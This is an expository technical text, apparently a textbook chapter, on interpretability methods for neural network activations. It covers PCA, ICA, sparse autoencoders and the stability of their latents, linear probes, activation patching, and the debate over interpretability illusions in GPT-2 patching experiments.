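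If two features have equal variance and perpendicular directions, every direction in their plane has the same variance, so PCA can't identify the features' directions. If the directions aren't perpendicular, PCA returns specific directions, but they are mixtures of the features' directions. For example, if two independent features have variance 1 and their directions have length one and are 60 degrees apart, the variance is highest, at 1.5, along the line halfway between them and lowest, at 0.5, perpendicular to that line. PCA returns these two directions, neither of which is the direction of a feature.

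### Independence

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the activations are mixtures of statistically independent quantities, called sources. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, and the extra constraint can be enough to determine the axes.

Let s_1 and s_2 be independent sources that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. There are four equally likely points, at the corners of a square. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

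| | Original axes | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Points | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | (0, 1.41), (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, −1.41) |
| Variance of each coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of the two coordinates | 0 | 0 |
| Kurtosis of each coordinate | 1 | 2 |

PCA uses only the variances and covariances, so it can't tell the two versions apart. Kurtosis can. (We take it here over the values of one coordinate for many inputs, whereas the earlier test for special axes took it over the coordinates of one activation vector.) On the original axes every value has a fourth power of 1, so the kurtosis is 1. After the rotation, half the values are zero and the other half have a fourth power of 4, so the average is 2. At an angle θ from the original axes, the kurtosis is

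1 + sin²(2θ),

which is lowest exactly on those axes. The rotated coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one of them is not zero, the other is.

This doesn't work for Gaussian sources. The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 is proportional to

exp(−s_1²/2) exp(−s_2²/2) = exp(−‖s‖²/2).

The probability density of s depends only on its length, so rotating s doesn't change its distribution, and the original axes can't be recovered from any amount of data.

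Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that if an invertible matrix mixes independent sources, and at most one of them is Gaussian, the distribution of the mixtures determines the sources up to their order, sign and scale. Two Gaussian sources would be ambiguous because, once scaled to equal variance, they can be rotated into new variables that are also independent. A single Gaussian source avoids this problem because there is no other Gaussian source to combine it with. The proof uses an older theorem that if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, any variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian.

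In practice, ICA first stretches the data so that every direction has a variance of 1. That leaves only a rotation to find, and ICA searches for the one that makes the coordinates as independent as possible, often by making them as far from Gaussian as possible. It could recover the two features 60 degrees apart that PCA mixed up, as long as at most one of them is Gaussian.

Independence is a strong assumption. If dogs and snow appear together more often than chance predicts, for example, the theorem no longer applies. Standard ICA also finds at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, but a network may represent more features than that.

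### Sparsity

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid this limit. An SAE turns an activation vector h into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from it. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*,

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z, called a latent, has a reading direction (a row of W_enc) and a writing direction (a column of W_dec). Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping z sparse. In one common design, σ is ReLU and the loss includes an L1 penalty on z. In another, called TopK, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

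Sparsity can distinguish between rotated sets of axes. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and "snow" has (0, 1). Representing a picture with only a dog takes one latent if the latents lie along these directions, but two if they lie along the diagonals.

But sparsity can also favour directions we didn't want. A picture with a dog in snow has the activation vector (1, 1), which takes two latents to describe. If the SAE has room for a third latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can describe the picture with that one alone. This third latent represents "dog in snow", even if the network only ever processes dogs and snow separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that this happens in practice. Larger SAEs add concepts that smaller ones missed, but they may also learn narrower, composed concepts because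 these improve sparsity.

### Does the method rotate with the layer?

We can check whether a method depends on the arbitrary axes of a linear layer by rotating all the activation vectors and running the method again. It passes if it returns the original directions, rotated in the same way. The same check works for any invertible map M, except that writing directions should be multiplied by M and reading directions by (M⁻¹)ᵀ.

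| Method | Passes for rotations | Passes for all invertible maps |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the unit that best matches a label | No | No |
| Difference of class means | Yes | Yes, as a writing direction |
| Linear probe without a penalty | Yes | Yes, as a reading direction, if the best weights are unique |
| Linear probe with a penalty on squared weights | Yes | No |
| PCA | Yes, if no variances are equal | No |
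| ICA | Yes | Yes |
| SAE loss | Yes | No |

PCA fails when the space is stretched because stretching changes the variances. If two perpendicular directions have variances of 9 and 4, stretching the second tenfold raises its variance to 400 and reverses the order of the components. SAEs also fail, because the squared error then gives 100 times as much weight to mistakes along the stretched axis. Neither failure matters in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, which permits only rotations. But an attention head's values permit any invertible map, so PCA can give different answers for two equivalent versions of the same head.

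The row for SAEs applies only to the loss. If we rotate the activations and the SAE's starting weights together, the loss stays the same, but Adam will generally take different steps. An SAE trained with Adam can therefore depend on the layer's axes even though its objective doesn't.

A method can pass the check without finding meaningful directions. PCA passes in the 60-degree example but still returns two mixtures. Failing the check isn't always a defect, because if training has lined up features with units, a method that relies on individual units can use that alignment.

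### Do sparse autoencoders find the same directions twice?

If sparsity determined the directions as firmly as independence does in Comon's theorem, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the output of an MLP block in Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 latents, on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents one to one and counted a latent as shared if its reading and writing directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

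Only 42 percent of latents were shared, and the figure was 30 percent for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. After training nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, Paulo and Belrose still found that about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these unmatched latents had convincing explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

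Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream and calculated how often each latent reappeared in the other 95. About 52 percent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often.

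The unstable latents weren't random, though, because they spanned a similar region of activation space in each run even though their individual directions differed. The effective rank of this region was about 60 percent of the layer's dimension, compared with 80 percent for the region spanned by the stable latents.

To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane more than expected by chance. Choosing directions within that plane is much like choosing axes for a linear layer. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it explains all the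 unstable latents in GPT-2.

Stability also depends on how sparse the latents are. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on a residual stream with 512 coordinates. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in both other runs:

| Latents active at once | Stable latents |
|---|---|
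| 64 | 64.2% |
| 128 | 55.7% |
| 256 | 3.4% |

An SAE that can use 256 latents to describe 512 numbers is hardly sparse, so it makes sense that the sparsity assumption no longer determines the directions. Latents that were almost never active account for part of the drop, but only about 16 percent of the others were stable.

As a control, Lim and colleagues also randomly rotated one of the two SAEs being compared. After the rotation, no pair of latents reached a cosine similarity of 0.7, so chance alignment among thousands of directions doesn't explain the matches between real runs.

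Latents with many close neighbours were more stable, and crowding was the best single predictor of stability tested. This was unexpected, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to rotate. A latent in a crowded region might be matched to a neighbour of its true counterpart, so the matches were checked by comparing when the latents were active. The typical correlation between matched latents' activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

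Choosing an SAE involves a trade-off between how stable its latents are and how much of the variance in the activations it explains. In the GPT-2 experiments, SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty had fewer than 1 percent unstable latents but explained 83 to 86 percent of the variance. TopK with 64 active latents explained 89 percent. Longer training helped TopK only up to a point, and about 8 percent of its latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a different sparse coding method that is more consistent between runs and about as good as the best SAEs at concentrating information in a few latents.

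All three stability studies used the same data order for every run. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the runs easier to match, so the figures may be too high for SAEs trained independently.

Stability still provides information that a plausible label doesn't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, but automatic explanations could still score well. However, a reproducible direction can be wrong, as in the 60-degree example, where PCA gives the same mixtures every time.

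### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

If we already have labels, we can test whether SAE latents predict them better than a probe on the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports that SAEs seemed to have an advantage when the researchers combined latents from several tokens, but that this advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens. The survey adds that studies more favourable to SAEs used different tasks, classifiers and baselines, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

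Results on images also depend on the task. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) trained probes on the latents of SAEs and of a variant that groups latents into blocks. These probes did better than probes on the raw activations at classifying photographs, but not at outlining objects or estimating depth. Probes on latents can do better because the latents z are nonlinear functions of h, so a linear probe on z can compute functions of h that a linear probe on h can't.

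A single latent from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is usually at a disadvantage to a linear probe, which has labels and can use every dimension of the activations. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a physics model with 256-dimensional activations. A linear probe predicted errors in the reconstructed angle of a particle with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the researchers' checks for this property. An SAE is more useful when we don't know what to look for.

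### Tokens as a reference

Avrahamy and colleagues' rotation method splits an MLP neuron's weights into several directions. It adds the assumption that a direction is meaningful if it strongly promotes or suppresses a few tokens without affecting the rest.

The method used by Avrahamy and colleagues resembles ICA, because both search for directions that give values whose distribution is far from Gaussian. In ICA these are the direction's values over inputs, while Avrahamy and colleagues use its inner products with the token vectors, which rotate with the residual stream.

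Starting from a neuron's weight vector w, the method looks for a rotated version v that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(v, w),

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part rewards high kurtosis, and the second keeps v close to w, since otherwise the search could end at a direction that has nothing to do with the neuron. The method then hides the tokens that stood out most and searches again, up to 50 times per neuron. Rotating the residual stream changes neither part of the formula, so the criterion passes the rotation check. It doesn't pass for all invertible maps, because they can change the cosine.

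The assumption has some independent support. Other researchers had already identified neurons that each represent a single concept. In Llama-2-7B, a typical one had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, and in OLMo-7B, higher than 95 percent.

To evaluate the directions, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one, then write some texts that fit the description and some that didn't. A direction passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Average scores were 0.46 to 0.71 for their method, 0.33 to 0.49 for directions from SAEs, and 0.17 to 0.25 for a random baseline. The SAEs were at a disadvantage because their developers had trained them to describe residual-stream activations, not to split up neurons. FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, did no better than chance when applied to the neurons'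 weights.

The criterion helps find directions in the residual stream, but only near directions that some neuron already reads from or writes to. It also favours concepts that correspond to a few tokens, and it can't be applied to a network without a vocabulary, such as an image classifier.

### From correlation to use

Probes, PCA, ICA and SAEs all find patterns in activations, but a network doesn't necessarily use those patterns. In the rotated dog-and-snow network, a probe for "dog but not snow" would work perfectly by reading the first hidden unit, but that unit's output weight is zero, so it has no effect on the output.

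We can test whether a network uses a direction by intervening along it. Ablation is one way. Another is activation patching, which replaces part of the activation vector for one input with the corresponding part for another. For a direction v of length one, patching from input A into input B gives

h_B + ⟨h_A − h_B, v⟩v.

The patched vector has A's projection onto v and otherwise matches B's activation vector. For example, we could patch from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower (A) into one about the Colosseum (B). If the model then places the Colosseum in Paris, v seems to encode the landmark's location.

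Distributed alignment search (DAS), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, automates the search for such directions. It trains v so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way, but success doesn't guarantee that the network uses the direction.

### A patch through an inactive pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a linear network with three hidden units to explain the problem. When the input is a single number x, the hidden vector is (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is x.

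Unit 3 seems to do all the work. Unit 1 also contains x, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1:

| Direction | Hidden vector after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
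| Units 1 and 2 in equal parts, (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone has no effect, but patching along their mixture has the same effect as patching unit 3. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from unit 1 and transfers half of it to unit 2, which doubles it on the way to the output. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores x along this direction.

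Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In their task, a sentence names two people, one of them gives something away, and the model should name the other as the recipient. Earlier work had shown that certain attention heads pass on information about which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 hardly matters. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this information in that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after the layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

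| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later steps read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP, patching one direction had a large effect, while patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the correct answer. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of it that the MLP's output matrix ignores. This matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so the disconnected directions, which it ignores, span at least 2,304 dimensions.

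They then ran DAS on an MLP with random weights in the same place, and the direction it found had an even stronger effect. So the success of the patch depended more on where the MLP was in the network than on anything it had learned.

### The critics' reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can also have a large disconnected part.

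They support this with the three-unit network. Unit 3 is supposed to be the genuine direction, but with output weights of (0, 2, 1), most of that direction also has no effect on the output. The part that does have an effect is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector without rescaling it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, or 20 percent of the full effect, so by this test even unit 3 would be an illusion.

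However, the calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length of 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length one, and claim that this would make the apparent illusion larger. But rescaling gives (0, 0.89, 0.45), and patching along that direction raises the output all the way to 5. The mixture of units 1 and 2 leaves the same direction after rescaling, so it passes the test too. In a network with a single output, the test gives the same result for both, so the example doesn't support what either side uses it to show.

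The three-unit network also has a deeper problem, which Makelov and colleagues acknowledge themselves. It is linear, so we can rotate it:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | x | 0 | x |
| Original output weight | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rotated value | 0.71x | −1.22x | 0 |
| Rotated output weight | 1.41 | 0 | 1.73 |

The supposedly illusory direction has become unit 1, which now carries x to the output. The old unit 3 has become (0, −0.82, 0.58), a mixture of a disconnected unit and a dormant one. The network still computes the same function, but the two directions have swapped roles, so which one counts as illusory depends on the choice of axes.

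The direction (1, 0, 1) has a better claim to being meaningful than either of the other two, because every hidden vector this network produces is a multiple of it. Wu and colleagues also emphasise this line. Patching along it gives (5, 0, 5), which is the hidden vector for the input 5. The other two successful patches give (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. This argument holds in every rotated version, because the line rotates with the activations.

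The MLP direction in GPT-2 is harder to justify by a rotation. Makelov and colleagues point out that swapping the roles there would mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, even though different parts of a transformer seem to do different jobs. They acknowledge that the MLP could contain two genuine signals that normally cancel out, but they think this unlikely because the same argument would apply to nearly every MLP between two parts of the network that communicate through the stream.

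Wu and colleagues also question whether the experiment found any structure that needs explaining, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer to the other name in only 4.2 percent of cases. A shift in preference can look large without changing any answers. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the model's preference for the correct name halves, but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half of the preference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer.

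The two groups' measurements largely agree. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching changed the answer as intended in about 70 percent of cases in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in places like the residual stream, which all information about a token must pass through, and checking which parts of the model write to a direction and read from it. The attention heads known to send the information wrote to the direction they found in the stream, and that direction was close to the one the receiving heads were most sensitive to (cosine similarity 0.78).
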